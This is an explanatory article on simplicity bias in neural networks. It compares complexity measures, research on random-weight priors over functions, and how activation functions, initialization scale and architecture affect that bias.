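# How activation functions, initialization scale and architecture change the simplicity bias of neural networks

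## How simplicity is measured in untrained and trained networks

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. Training adjusts them until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Modern networks have enough parameters to match the same examples in an enormous number of ways. Most of these would be useless on new inputs, yet trained networks often handle new inputs well. A common explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of a network, untrained or trained, to compute simpler functions than one drawn uniformly at random.

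Researchers disagree about where simplicity bias comes from. Some think nearly every network has it, while others attribute it to particular components, such as the activation function, or to training that starts from small weights. Judging between these views requires knowing what each experiment measured, because studies use "complexity" and "bias" in several senses.

### Networks, weights and training

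A network consists of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each number in the new list comes from a unit, which multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant offset, and passes the sum through a nonlinear activation function. Two common activation functions are ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. Without activation functions, extra layers wouldn't let the network compute any new functions, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

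Small networks can compute recognizable functions. Suppose a network takes three bits as input and outputs 1 whenever its final sum is above zero. A single unit with weights 1, 1, 1 and offset −1.5 computes the majority of the three bits, and one with weights 1, 0, 0 and offset −0.5 copies the first bit. No single unit can compute parity, which is 1 when the number of ones is odd, but a network with a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of three ReLU units can. If s is the number of ones, then ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s−1) + 2·ReLU(s−2) equals 0, 1, 0, 1 for s = 0, 1, 2, 3.

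Layers differ in how they connect units to inputs:

- In a fully connected layer, every unit has its own weight for every incoming number. Nothing in the layer encodes which inputs are neighbours.
- A convolutional layer looks at a small window of the input, such as a patch of pixels, and applies the same weights at every position of the window. A pattern therefore produces the same response wherever in the image it appears.
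- A recurrent layer reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a running list of numbers, its state, which it updates with the same weights at each step. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a widely used kind, with extra units that control how much of the state survives each step.
- An attention layer compares each element of a sequence with the others, converts the comparisons into proportions that add up to one, and uses those proportions to average information from across the sequence. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, alternate attention layers with small fully connected ones.

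Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, usually centred on zero. Their typical size is called the initialization scale, and it can differ widely between networks described as random. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, drew weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation 10 in one experiment. In another they used Xavier initialization, a common recipe in which the standard deviation shrinks as layers get wider. At 256 hidden units, Xavier weights have a standard deviation of 1/16, so the two sets of weights differ in scale by a factor of 160.

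Training then usually uses gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. The gradient of the loss shows which way to change each weight to reduce the loss, and the algorithm moves all the weights a small step that way, then repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Adam, a common alternative, also adapts the step size for each weight.

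### The prior over functions

Different weights can produce the same function. For instance, doubling every weight and offset of the majority unit above changes none of its eight outputs. The prior over functions measures how much of the space of weights produces each function. It is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes that function.

For small inputs, the prior can be estimated by brute-force sampling. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and one output bit. They drew random weights, recorded the output on all 128 possible inputs, and used the resulting 128-bit string to identify the function. They repeated this up to ten billion times and counted how often each string appeared.

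The natural comparison is a function drawn uniformly at random, with each input's output set by a fair coin flip. There are 2^(2ⁿ) functions from n bits to one bit, which gives 256 for three bits and 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, for seven. Ten billion uniform draws from the seven-bit functions would almost certainly contain no repeats. If a function appears even twice in such a sample from a network, that is evidence against a uniform prior, even without a measure of the function's complexity.

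When probabilities are estimated by counting, a function that appears once in N draws gets an estimate of 1/N, though its true probability may be far lower, so Valle Pérez and colleagues dropped such functions from their plots. Listing every input is impossible for larger networks, so the researchers drew weights for a convolutional network and recorded its answers on 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images. The "function" in that experiment is only the list of those answers. For very wide untrained networks, a formula called the conjugate kernel can replace the sampling.

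It also matters whether a result gives the probability of each function or the total probability at each level of complexity. Because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, a network could give each simple function a million times the probability of each complex one and still compute a complex function on most random draws of the weights. A plot of probability against complexity, with one point per function, shows the individual probabilities, while a histogram of the complexities obtained from random weights shows the totals. The histogram should be compared with the uniform baseline.

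### Four measures of complexity

**Entropy** depends only on how evenly a function splits its inputs. If p is the fraction of inputs with output 1, then

H(f) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 for a constant function and 1 for an even split. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, used it to capture how unbalanced a function's two classes of input are, as a complement to earlier work on smoothness. Almost all Boolean functions have high entropy: on seven bits, about 98% of uniform draws have an entropy above 0.97. It is a crude measure, though. The string 101010… has the maximum entropy, and no one would call it complex.

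**Lempel-Ziv complexity** is an attempt to capture that kind of regularity. The ideal measure would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the function's list of outputs, but no algorithm can compute it. Lempel-Ziv complexity borrows a compression algorithm from 1976 instead. The algorithm reads the string from the left and closes a "word" as soon as the current stretch is one that has not occurred earlier, where an earlier occurrence may overlap the current one. For a string x of length N containing W(x) words, the version that Valle Pérez and colleagues used is

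K(x) = log₂ N · [W(x) + W(x reversed)] / 2,

with K(x) = log₂ N for a constant string. Uniform draws score close to the top of the range, because a string of coin flips has few repetitions to exploit.

Lempel-Ziv complexity appears to capture useful detail that entropy misses. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks on target functions whose entropy was exactly 1, the error on new inputs still varied considerably and rose with the target's Lempel-Ziv complexity. But the measure misses some regularities. For example, the digits of π look random to a compression algorithm, although a short program can print them. The measure also depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, which is not a property of the function. Valle Pérez and colleagues list them in numerical order and regard the effect of ordering as negligible for simple orderings.

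**Degree** comes from writing a function as a polynomial. Write each bit as −1 or +1 in place of 0 or 1. Every Boolean function then has exactly one expansion as a sum of products of input bits,

f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) · ∏_{i∈S} x_i,

where S runs over all subsets of the input bits. This is the Fourier expansion, and the degree of a term is the number of bits multiplied together in it. High-degree terms play the part that high frequencies play in sound: they change sign with the smallest changes of input. The squares of the coefficients, known as weights (no relation to the weights of a network), add up to 1, so they show how a function divides itself among the degrees.

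The degree of a whole function is that of its highest-degree term with a nonzero coefficient. This is a crude summary, since about 93% of seven-bit functions have the full degree of 7, some of them with almost no weight there. The distribution of weight over degrees is more informative. The baseline is a uniformly random function, for which every coefficient has mean 0 and variance 2⁻ⁿ (an exercise in the textbook by O'Donnell, 2021), so all 2ⁿ terms have equal weight on average. Most subsets of n bits contain roughly n/2 of them, so most of a random function's weight is at middling degrees, with an average of n/2.

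**Average sensitivity** is the most direct of the four. Take an input, flip each bit in turn, and count how many of the flips change the output. The average of this count over all inputs is

s(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ_x #{ i : f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped) }.

Average sensitivity ranges from 0 to n, the number of input bits. Bhattamishra and colleagues divide it by n to compare inputs of different lengths, which gives the probability that flipping one random bit of a random input changes the output. For functions drawn uniformly from all Boolean functions, this probability averages 1/2, because the outputs before and after the flip are independent coin flips. On 20 bits, nearly all functions lie within 0.001 of that average. When listing all inputs would take too long, the sensitivity can be estimated from a sample, and for inputs longer than ten bits they used 10,000 random strings.

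A function can have low average sensitivity simply because it is almost constant. For example, the function that outputs 1 only when all seven bits are 1 has an average sensitivity of 7/64, or about 0.11. O'Donnell's (2012) lecture notes, *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, give the inequality s(f) ≥ 4p(1 − p), where p is again the fraction of inputs with output 1. A function that outputs 1 on exactly half of its inputs therefore has an average sensitivity of at least 1, and a function that copies a single bit has exactly 1. If an experiment finds sensitivities well below 1, part of the effect is that the networks give the same output on nearly all inputs.

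### The measures on three bits

With three input bits, you can check all of this by hand. The table lists each function's outputs on the inputs 000, 001, 010 and so on up to 111.

| Function | Outputs | Entropy | Lempel-Ziv complexity | Degree | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0 | 00000000 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the first bit | 00001111 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy the second bit | 00110011 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
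| Majority | 00010111 | 1 | 12 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Parity | 01101001 | 1 | 15 | 3 | 3 |

The constant function has sensitivity 0 because no flip changes its output, copying has sensitivity 1 because only the copied bit matters, and parity has sensitivity 3 because every flip matters. The lecture notes *Influence and Stability* (Bun, 2022) also use these functions as standard examples. For majority, no single flip changes the output at 000 or 111. At each of the other six inputs, the vote is two against one, and flipping either of the two majority bits reverses it, so two flips matter. The average sensitivity of majority is therefore (6 × 2)/8 = 1.5.

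The Lempel-Ziv column is based on the number of words each string splits into. Copying the first bit gives 0 · 0001 · 111, which is three words (a leftover at the end counts as one), while parity gives 0 · 1 · 10 · 100 · 1, which is five. The reversed strings have the same counts here, and the counts are multiplied by log₂ 8 = 3. Copying the second bit is the same function as copying the first, up to a relabelling of the inputs, but it has a higher score and ties with majority, which shows that the measure depends on input order. Eight characters are far too few for a compression algorithm to work well, so the size of this distortion should not carry over to strings of 128.

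The Fourier expansion of majority is

Maj(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

With two bits at +1 and the third at −1, for example, the right-hand side is ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1, as it should be. Each coefficient squares to 1/4. The three single-bit terms therefore put a weight of 3/4 at degree 1, and the triple product puts 1/4 at degree 3. (O'Donnell's lecture notes print the two weights as 1/2 each, a slip that the coefficients in the same notes correct.) Multiplying each degree by its weight and adding gives

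1 × 3/4 + 3 × 1/4 = 1.5,

which is the average sensitivity again.

This agreement holds in general. For bit i, consider half the difference between f with that bit set to +1 and f with it set to −1. This is ±1 at inputs where flipping bit i changes the output and 0 elsewhere, so the average of its square is the fraction of inputs at which bit i matters. Applied to the polynomial, the same operation deletes every term without x_i and removes x_i from the rest. For the first bit of majority, it leaves ½ − ½x₂x₃, which is 0 when the other two bits agree and 1 when they differ, so the first bit matters at half of the inputs. In general, the fraction of inputs at which bit i matters equals the total weight of the terms containing x_i. Summing over all the bits therefore counts each term's weight as many times as the term's degree.

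Average sensitivity is the average degree of a function, so results about one can be restated in terms of the other. A finding of low frequency is therefore nearly the same as a finding of low sensitivity, whereas low entropy and low Lempel-Ziv complexity are separate findings.

Very small examples are useful for checking formulas but are a poor way to judge how simple a function is. A random three-bit function, the baseline, has expected weights of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8 at degrees 0 to 3, for an average degree of 1.5. Majority on three bits, which most people would call a simple rule, has the same average degree, so it is exactly as sensitive as a random function is on average. The difference grows with the number of bits. Majority has an average degree of about 2.2 on seven bits, against a baseline of 3.5, and about 8 on 101 bits, against 50.5.

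### Three claims under one name

All of these measures apply to a network before, during or after training. The term "simplicity bias" now refers to three different claims.

One claim about simplicity bias is that an untrained network's prior over functions favours simple ones. The test is to draw weights at random, measure the complexity of the functions they produce, and compare it with the complexity of functions drawn uniformly at random. This requires no training data.

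Another claim is that a network computes simple functions early in training and more complex ones later. To test this, Bhattamishra and colleagues assigned random labels to 1,000 random 40-bit strings, trained transformers and LSTMs until they fitted every label, and measured average sensitivity after each pass through the data. Sensitivity rose during training. Such a rise is compatible with any final level of sensitivity, since a network that learns parity perfectly ends at the maximum even if it gets there gradually.

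The last claim is that, among all the functions that fit the training data, the trained network computes a simple one. These functions all give the same outputs on the training inputs, so the claim is only about the outputs on other inputs.

A simplicity bias can favour the wrong function, and which function it favours depends on how simplicity is measured. Suppose a network is trained on the majority vote of three input bits for every input except 011 and 100. Four functions fit this data, including majority and copying the first bit. Under a uniform prior all four are equally likely, so each missing answer is as likely to be 0 as 1. A preference for low average sensitivity selects copying the first bit, which has an average sensitivity of 1. A preference for low entropy favours the other two functions, which give one output for three inputs and the opposite output for the other five.

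Bayes' rule would connect the untrained network to the trained one if training amounted to drawing random weights repeatedly until one draw fitted the data. Each function that fits the data would then come up in proportion to its prior probability, so only the prior would favor one over another. Gradient descent does not literally work this way, and whether it gives similar results is an empirical question. Mingard and colleagues think the prior mostly determines which function gradient descent finds, but allow that the optimizer may add biases of its own.

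Recent evidence suggests that the effect of initialization scale on a trained network's simplicity depends on how the network is trained. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, on CIFAR-10 from 25 different initialization scales. They measured accuracy on new images rather than complexity, so this evidence is indirect. With plain SGD, a low learning rate (a small step size) and batches of 128 images, a nine-layer network fitted over 99.5% of its training labels at every scale, but accuracy on new images differed by 26.5 percentage points between the best and worst scales. Training for 5,000 epochs, or passes through the data, instead of 300 barely changed the gap. With Adam, the gap was 4.3 points. It disappeared with a well-tuned SGD recipe that included a larger learning rate, momentum, weight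 decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) and altered copies of the training images.

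## The view that neural networks are simple by default

Ard Louis, a physicist at Oxford, and his colleagues have argued since 2018 that simple functions take up a far larger share of the space of weights than complex ones do. If so, almost any procedure that searches for weights fitting the data should find a simple function first, and the details of training should matter little. They point out that full gradient descent produces networks that generalize about as well as those from SGD, and so do some methods that use no gradients. If the choice of optimizer makes so little difference, the cause is probably something these methods have in common. Valle Pérez and colleagues concluded that it is the prior over functions, and that the usual refinements of training mostly add a few percentage points of accuracy.

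### The seven-bit experiment

Their main evidence comes from sampling the small seven-bit ReLU network. They ranked the functions by how often each appeared among the ten billion draws. The function at rank r had a probability close to

P(r) = 1 / (r · ln N), with N = 2¹²⁸.

This is Zipf's law, a pattern best known from word frequencies. Since ln N is about 89, the most common function should come up in about 1.1% of draws and the hundredth most common in about 0.011%. Under a uniform prior, every function has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The match is striking because N is the number of seven-bit functions, which leaves the formula with no parameters to fit to the data. If the law held for all N functions, their probabilities would span about 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can reveal only the first eight or so, and applying the law beyond them is extrapolation.

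The curve barely moved when Valle Pérez and colleagues switched between normal and uniform distributions of weights or changed the variance. Some insensitivity to scale comes with the choice of ReLU and isn't shared by tanh, so this result doesn't establish that initialization scale has no effect on the prior in general. Doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output. Doubling every weight in a ReLU network without offsets therefore multiplies the final sum by a positive number, which can't change the output bit. If the network has offsets, doubling the weights can change the bit for some inputs.

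Using 100 million draws, they plotted each function's probability against its Lempel-Ziv complexity. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. The result was similar when they measured complexity by the length of a minimized Boolean formula, or by how easily small changes to the input alter the output.

For the convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images, the probability of each set of 1,000 answers was calculated using the conjugate kernel. Among 250 random draws of the weights, the more probable sets had fewer images close to an input with a different answer.

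### The exponential bound

In the seven-bit plot, the most probable functions at each level of complexity lie near a line that falls exponentially:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b).

Here K(f) is the Lempel-Ziv complexity of f, or another computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on the function. The bound comes from *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018), which deals with any fixed process that turns randomly chosen inputs into outputs, such as the folding of RNA sequences into shapes. For a neural network, the "input" is the list of weights and the "output" is the function the network computes.

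The reasoning behind the bound is that a probable output must be easy to describe. Anyone who knows the process can, in principle, work out the probability of every output and give the probable ones short codewords, much as Morse code gives E a single dot. An output x of probability P(x) then needs a codeword of about log₂(1/P(x)) bits. A program that prints x needs only a description of the process and this codeword, so the Kolmogorov complexity of x is at most

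log₂(1/P(x)) + (length of the description of the process) + (a small constant).

Rearranging this gives an exponential upper bound on P(x). The bound weakens as the description of the process gets longer, and it rules out almost nothing if that description is as long as that of a typical output.

This has been proved for true Kolmogorov complexity and sufficiently complex outputs, but applying it to neural networks takes some heuristic steps. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the process has a short description because a program only has to read the weights and evaluate the network on every input. The length of that program grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of input bits n, while a typical function takes 2ⁿ bits to describe. The argument is convincing for long inputs, but with seven input bits a typical function takes only 128 bits to describe, and a program that runs a neural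 network is not obviously shorter than 128 bits.

The argument also relies on a heuristic when it replaces Kolmogorov complexity with Lempel-Ziv complexity, which can be computed. This works only if the process rarely produces outputs that look complex but have a short description, such as the digits of π. Valle Pérez and colleagues call this perhaps the least understood of their conditions, and Mingard and colleagues say that no one has fully explained why Lempel-Ziv complexity works so well on small systems.

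The most important gap is that the bound doesn't imply any bias. A uniform prior gives every Boolean function of seven bits a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, and no function takes much more than 128 bits to describe, so it satisfies the bound too. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this. They claim that if a network's prior is biased, the bias will follow the bound, and they found by experiment that the prior is biased.

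The bound also allows a simple function to be rare. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) describes many simple but improbable outputs as a characteristic sign of simplicity bias, though it says researchers don't yet fully understand which systems show the bias. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019), outputs with probabilities far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Parity may be one such output, since the weights that computed it in the three-bit example (1, −2 and 2, with evenly spaced offsets) form a very regular list. Most lists of weights are irregular, so functions of this kind can't account for much of the total probability.

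Dingle and colleagues can estimate the constants without much sampling. Dividing the logarithm of the number of possible functions, N, by the highest complexity among them gives a rough value for *a*. With *b* near zero, the bound then falls from about 1 for the simplest functions to about 1/N for the most complex, regardless of the network's internal structure. Supporters of the view consider this generality a strength. It suggests that adding parameters to an already expressive network should hardly change its prior, and *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) lists deep networks alongside protein structures and models of financial markets as systems with the same bias. Mingard and colleagues also see a drawback, since a bound that depends so weakly on the network may miss differences between architectures that matter in practice.

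### From the prior to accuracy on new data

The prior matters to supporters mainly because it could explain generalization. Valle Pérez and colleagues make the connection with a theorem from learning theory. Let U be the set of functions that fit all m training labels, and P(U) the probability that a network with random weights computes one of them. For a learner that picks a function from U in proportion to its prior probability, the expected error ε on new inputs satisfies

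−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set. The more probable the training labels are under the prior, the lower the guaranteed error. To apply this to a trained network, they have to assume that SGD picks functions in roughly the same proportions.

They tested the formula on 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after merging the ten digits into two classes. For a convolutional network, the guaranteed maximum error was 13.4% and the actual error was 2.3%. On CIFAR-10, the guaranteed maximum was 48.5%, barely better than guessing, and the actual error was 32.0%.

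The MNIST guarantee implies that P(U), the probability that randomly drawn weights fit all 10,000 labels, is about 10⁻⁶²⁰. That is far too small for anyone to fit the labels this way in practice, but it is about 10²³⁹⁰ times the probability of matching them with coin flips, which is 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. The formula turns this ratio into a useful guarantee.

### A proof for the smallest network

Mingard and colleagues proved that a bias exists in one very small network, a perceptron, which is a single unit that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero. Their perceptron has n inputs, each 0 or 1, and no offset (often called a threshold). Let T be the number of the 2ⁿ possible input combinations for which it outputs 1. They showed that with random weights, T is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

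To see why, fix the sizes of the weights and vary only their signs. Here is the case of two inputs with weights of size 1 and 2:

| Weights | Inputs with output 1 | T |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −2 | none | 0 |
| 1, −2 | 10 | 1 |
| −1, 2 | 01, 11 | 2 |
| 1, 2 | 10, 01, 11 | 3 |

For any n, each pattern of signs gives a different T. If we flip every bit of an input x that has a positive weight, then add up the sizes of the weights where the flipped input has a 1, the total equals the sum of the positive weights minus the weighted sum for x. The perceptron therefore outputs 1 on x exactly when this total is less than the sum of the positive weights. Flipping pairs up the inputs one to one, so T is the number of subsets of weight sizes that add up to less than the positive weights do. This number gives the place of the set of positive weights when all 2ⁿ subsets are ranked by their sums. Each subset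 has its own place in the ranking, so each pattern of signs has its own T.

The theorem requires all patterns of weight signs to be equally likely, whatever the sizes of the weights. Normal and uniform distributions centred on zero satisfy this. The theorem also requires that no two subsets of weight sizes have the same total. Ties have zero probability when the sizes vary continuously, but the theorem fails if weights are restricted to −1 and 1. Initialization scale has no effect, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves every output unchanged.

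On seven-bit inputs, a random perceptron outputs 0 for every input with probability 1/128, or about 0.8%. A function drawn uniformly at random does so with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, which is about 3 × 10³⁶ times smaller.

Most of that factor reflects how few functions a perceptron can compute. Mingard and colleagues' figures imply that a seven-input perceptron can compute about 8 billion functions with an offset and fewer without one. A random perceptron is at most about 65 million times as likely to output 0 everywhere as a function drawn uniformly from those it can compute. This is still a strong bias towards one very simple function.

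The theorem also implies that only 21% of random perceptrons on seven bits have an entropy above 0.97, compared with about 98% of functions drawn uniformly. The average entropy is about 0.72 for random perceptrons and 0.99 for uniformly drawn functions, so most random perceptrons are far from constant.

Mingard and colleagues also found a bias among functions with the same T. With seven input bits and T = 64, the seven most probable functions each copy a single input bit. The size of this bias depends on the weight distribution. With five input bits, a function that copies one particular bit is about three times as probable as the average function with the same T if the weights are uniformly distributed, and about ten times as probable if they are normally distributed.

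Writing the inputs as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1 removes the entropy bias. Opposite inputs then have opposite weighted sums, so the perceptron outputs 1 on exactly half of all inputs and its entropy is always 1. Mingard and colleagues regard this as a peculiarity of the perceptron without an offset, and they recover the entropy bias by adding hidden ReLU layers or an offset. With an offset, scale matters again, because an offset that is large enough relative to the weights outweighs the inputs and makes the perceptron almost always compute a constant function.

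### The distance to a different answer

A function can output 1 on few inputs and still be erratic about which ones. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved that the functions computed by deep random networks are smooth as well. Take any input of n bits and find the closest input that the network classifies differently. For very wide ReLU networks and large n, the average number of bits in which the two differ is at least

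√(n / (2π ln n)).

For 784 bits, this distance is about 4.3. For a function drawn uniformly at random, it is 1, because each of the n neighbouring inputs has an even chance of giving a different answer. De Palma and colleagues also considered flipping bits in random order until the answer changes. For the networks, the expected number of flips grows in proportion to n and was about n/3 in their simulations. A random function needs two flips on average.

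A rough argument explains both results. In a very wide network, flipping one bit changes the final sum by a random amount, with a standard deviation of about 2/√n times the sum's typical size. The largest of n such changes is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations. Always flipping the most effective bit therefore brings the sum to zero in about √(n / (8 ln n)) flips, close to the exact result. Random flips partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, so it takes about n/4 of them.

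The same calculation gives the average sensitivity, which is roughly (2/π)√n for a wide ReLU network without offsets. On 101 bits this is about 6, compared with 8 for a majority vote and 50.5 for a random function.

The distance theorem is only informative for long inputs. On seven bits, the formula gives a minimum distance below 1, which every function satisfies because changing the answer takes at least one bit flip. At 100 bits, De Palma and colleagues searched exhaustively in networks with two hidden layers and found that 38% of inputs were one bit flip from a different answer, compared with nearly all inputs for a random function.

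Smoothness also differs from having a short description. Parity has a short description, but flipping any input bit changes its output, and De Palma and colleagues infer that its probability in random networks is exponentially small in n. A random network can therefore be very unlikely to compute a function that a compression algorithm scores as simple.

To test whether training changes these distances, they trained 400 networks to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST images of 784 black-and-white pixels. For random pixel patterns, the average distance to a different answer was still close to 4.3 flips. For real images, it was much larger. In one batch of trained networks, the average was 10.5 flips for test images that the networks classified correctly and 2.3 for those they got wrong.

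### Untrained language models

Language models are much larger than any of these networks, and they produce sequences rather than single bits. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested for simplicity bias in GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. They repeatedly drew random weights for the model, had each untrained copy generate one sequence of ten binary symbols, and counted how often each sequence appeared. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated, so ten zeros have complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Only four of the 1,024 possible sequences have a complexity of 2 or less, but untrained models produced low-complexity sequences with exponentially higher probability. The bias was even stronger in trained GPT-2 models.

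Only repetition lowers a sequence's complexity under this measure, so the experiment can't show whether untrained models favour other kinds of regularity. Goldblum and colleagues also generated 100,000 sequences of length 100 and found that their average complexity was lower than that of coin-flip sequences, with an extremely small p-value. With samples that large, a test will detect even a tiny difference, so the p-value is poor evidence that the preference is strong.

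Goldblum and colleagues conclude from these and other experiments that a learner that prefers simple answers could do well on most problems people care about. "No free lunch" theorems state that, averaged over all possible problems, every learning algorithm does equally well on examples it hasn't seen. People often take this to mean that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed algorithm, but Goldblum and colleagues argue that nearly all of those possible problems are incompressible noise, whereas real datasets are highly compressible. To support their conclusion, they rearranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images with one pixel per column. Convolutional networks designed for photographs still learned to classify these images well.

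Proponents of this view think simple solutions are easy to find mostly because of the architecture, and that the optimizer contributes little. They also accept that the preference for simplicity has limits. A transformer does a bounded amount of computation on each input, so there are many short algorithms it can't carry out.

### How much depends on ReLU

Valle Pérez and colleagues used ReLU in both their fully connected and convolutional networks, but they expected many other kinds of deep network to have the same bias. They reasoned that the exponential bound applies to any process with a short description, and that swapping one activation function for another barely lengthens the description. But the bound only limits what a bias can look like, so it doesn't guarantee that a network with a different activation function has one.

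The perceptron theorem covers networks with no hidden units, so it requires no assumption about their activation function. Mingard and colleagues relied on ReLU when they extended the theorem to show that additional layers strengthen the bias. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, so its preference for repetition is evidence about an activation function closely related to the one in their proof.

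De Palma and colleagues were the most explicit about other activation functions. They argue that, for any activation function, the average number of input bits that must be flipped to change the network's answer still grows like √(n / ln n), where n is the number of input bits. But this distance is divided by the square root of a factor that measures how quickly the outputs for two nearby inputs drift apart. The factor never exceeds 1 for ReLU, but for tanh with some weight variances it grows exponentially with the number of layers. If it reached 10,000, inputs would need more than 850,000 bits before the average distance in the formula exceeded a single flip. The distance would still grow at the same rate, but a network of ordinary size could be about as erratic as a random function.

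Mingard and colleagues already knew of such a case in 2019. Yang and Salman had found settings in which the prior appeared uniform, and Mingard and colleagues traced this to weight variances deep in the chaotic regime, where nearby inputs become less alike from layer to layer. They thought this could happen with tanh or erf, a similar S-shaped function, but most likely not with ReLU. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues use this effect to adjust the prior by moving networks between the ordered and chaotic regimes. They still attribute the success of deep learning partly to a built-in preference for simple functions.

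## The view that particular components make networks simple

Damien Teney of the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland and his colleagues agree with Louis's group that generalization depends more on the space of weights than on gradient descent. But they don't think this makes every network simple. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Nicolicioiu et al., 2024) argues that an architecture's components set its preferred level of complexity, which can be low or high.

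If this view is right, networks have a simplicity bias because researchers have spent decades keeping the components that worked, largely on images, and dropping the rest. Some applications need different components. For example, a network can store a single picture by mapping each pixel's coordinates to its brightness. With ReLU, such a network tends to blur fine detail, so people often use sine or Gaussian activation functions instead.

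The argument has three parts. First, nearly all untrained networks of a given architecture have about the same complexity, c. Second, a trained network has complexity g(c), where g is an unknown increasing function. Third, the network generalizes best when g(c) is close to the complexity of the function it has to learn. Most of the evidence concerns the first part, though the group also trained networks on tasks such as modular arithmetic to test the other two.

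### Sampling functions on a grid

The networks in the main experiments take two numbers as input and return one, so each function can be drawn as a grayscale image. Teney and colleagues first draw each offset uniformly between −1 and 1 and each weight uniformly between −s and s, where

s = α · √(6 / (number of incoming units + number of outgoing units)).

With α = 1, this is a form of Xavier initialization. Raising α makes all the weights larger. They then compute the output on a 64 × 64 grid covering the square from −1 to 1 in each direction, and score the resulting image with three measures.

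The Fourier measure treats the image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a pair of frequencies k = (k₁, k₂), the number of cycles across the grid in each direction, and a strength |f̃(k)|. The score is the average frequency, weighted by strength:

C(f) = Σ_k |f̃(k)| · ‖k‖ / Σ_k |f̃(k)|, with ‖k‖ = √(k₁² + k₂²).

A single wave with three cycles along one axis and four along the other scores 5. The highest frequency that 64 points can capture is 32, and noise with equal strength at every frequency scores about 25. An image with half its strength at frequency 1 and half at 9 would also score 5, but Teney and colleagues checked that random networks don't produce such mixtures.

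The second measure replaces the waves with Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family that begins 1, x, 2x² − 1, and averages their order in the same way. For Lempel-Ziv complexity, Teney and colleagues sort the outputs into ten equal bands spanning their range, read the grid column by column, and count the entries in the dictionary the compression algorithm builds. Reading the grid in a spiral or a zigzag made little difference.

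*Neural Redshift* gives two slightly different versions of the Fourier formula. The sums start at frequency 1 in the main text, but the supplement includes frequency 0, which is the function's average value. Including it means that a large constant output lowers the score even if the rest of the function is erratic. The Lempel-Ziv measure avoids this problem because its ten bands span each function's own range, and it gave nearly identical results.

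Teney and colleagues rescale every measure so that the observed values run from 0 to 1. Their plots therefore show which networks are simpler than others but not how far any network is from a random function in absolute terms.

### The components one by one

| Component | Complexity of untrained networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Low at every depth and weight size tested |
| GELU, Swish, SELU | Low, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
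| Tanh, Gaussian, sine | Rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| More units per layer | No effect |
| Larger offsets | No effect |
| Layer normalization | Weight size stops mattering |
| Residual connections | Near the lowest level for every activation function |
| Multiplicative gating | Rises with depth and weight size, even with ReLU |

Almost every random ReLU network had low complexity, at depths of one to six layers and with multipliers from 1 to 10. ReLU networks can compute complex functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights that random sampling is very unlikely to produce.

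Teney and colleagues explain the insensitivity to weight size by noting that doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output. This means that multiplying all the weights by α has the same effect as dividing the first layer's offsets by α, the second layer's by α², and so on, and then multiplying the final output by a constant that doesn't affect any of the measures. So finding that weight size doesn't matter for ReLU is almost the same as finding that offset size doesn't matter. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same property to separate the size of the signal in a ReLU network from the angle between the signals for two inputs.

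**GELU, Swish and SELU** are smoother relatives of ReLU. Doubling their input doesn't exactly double their output, so weight size has some effect. For large inputs, though, all three behave much like ReLU: their output is almost proportional to positive inputs and stays near zero or a small constant for negative ones. Larger weights should therefore only make such a network behave more like a ReLU network, which would explain why its complexity rises so little.

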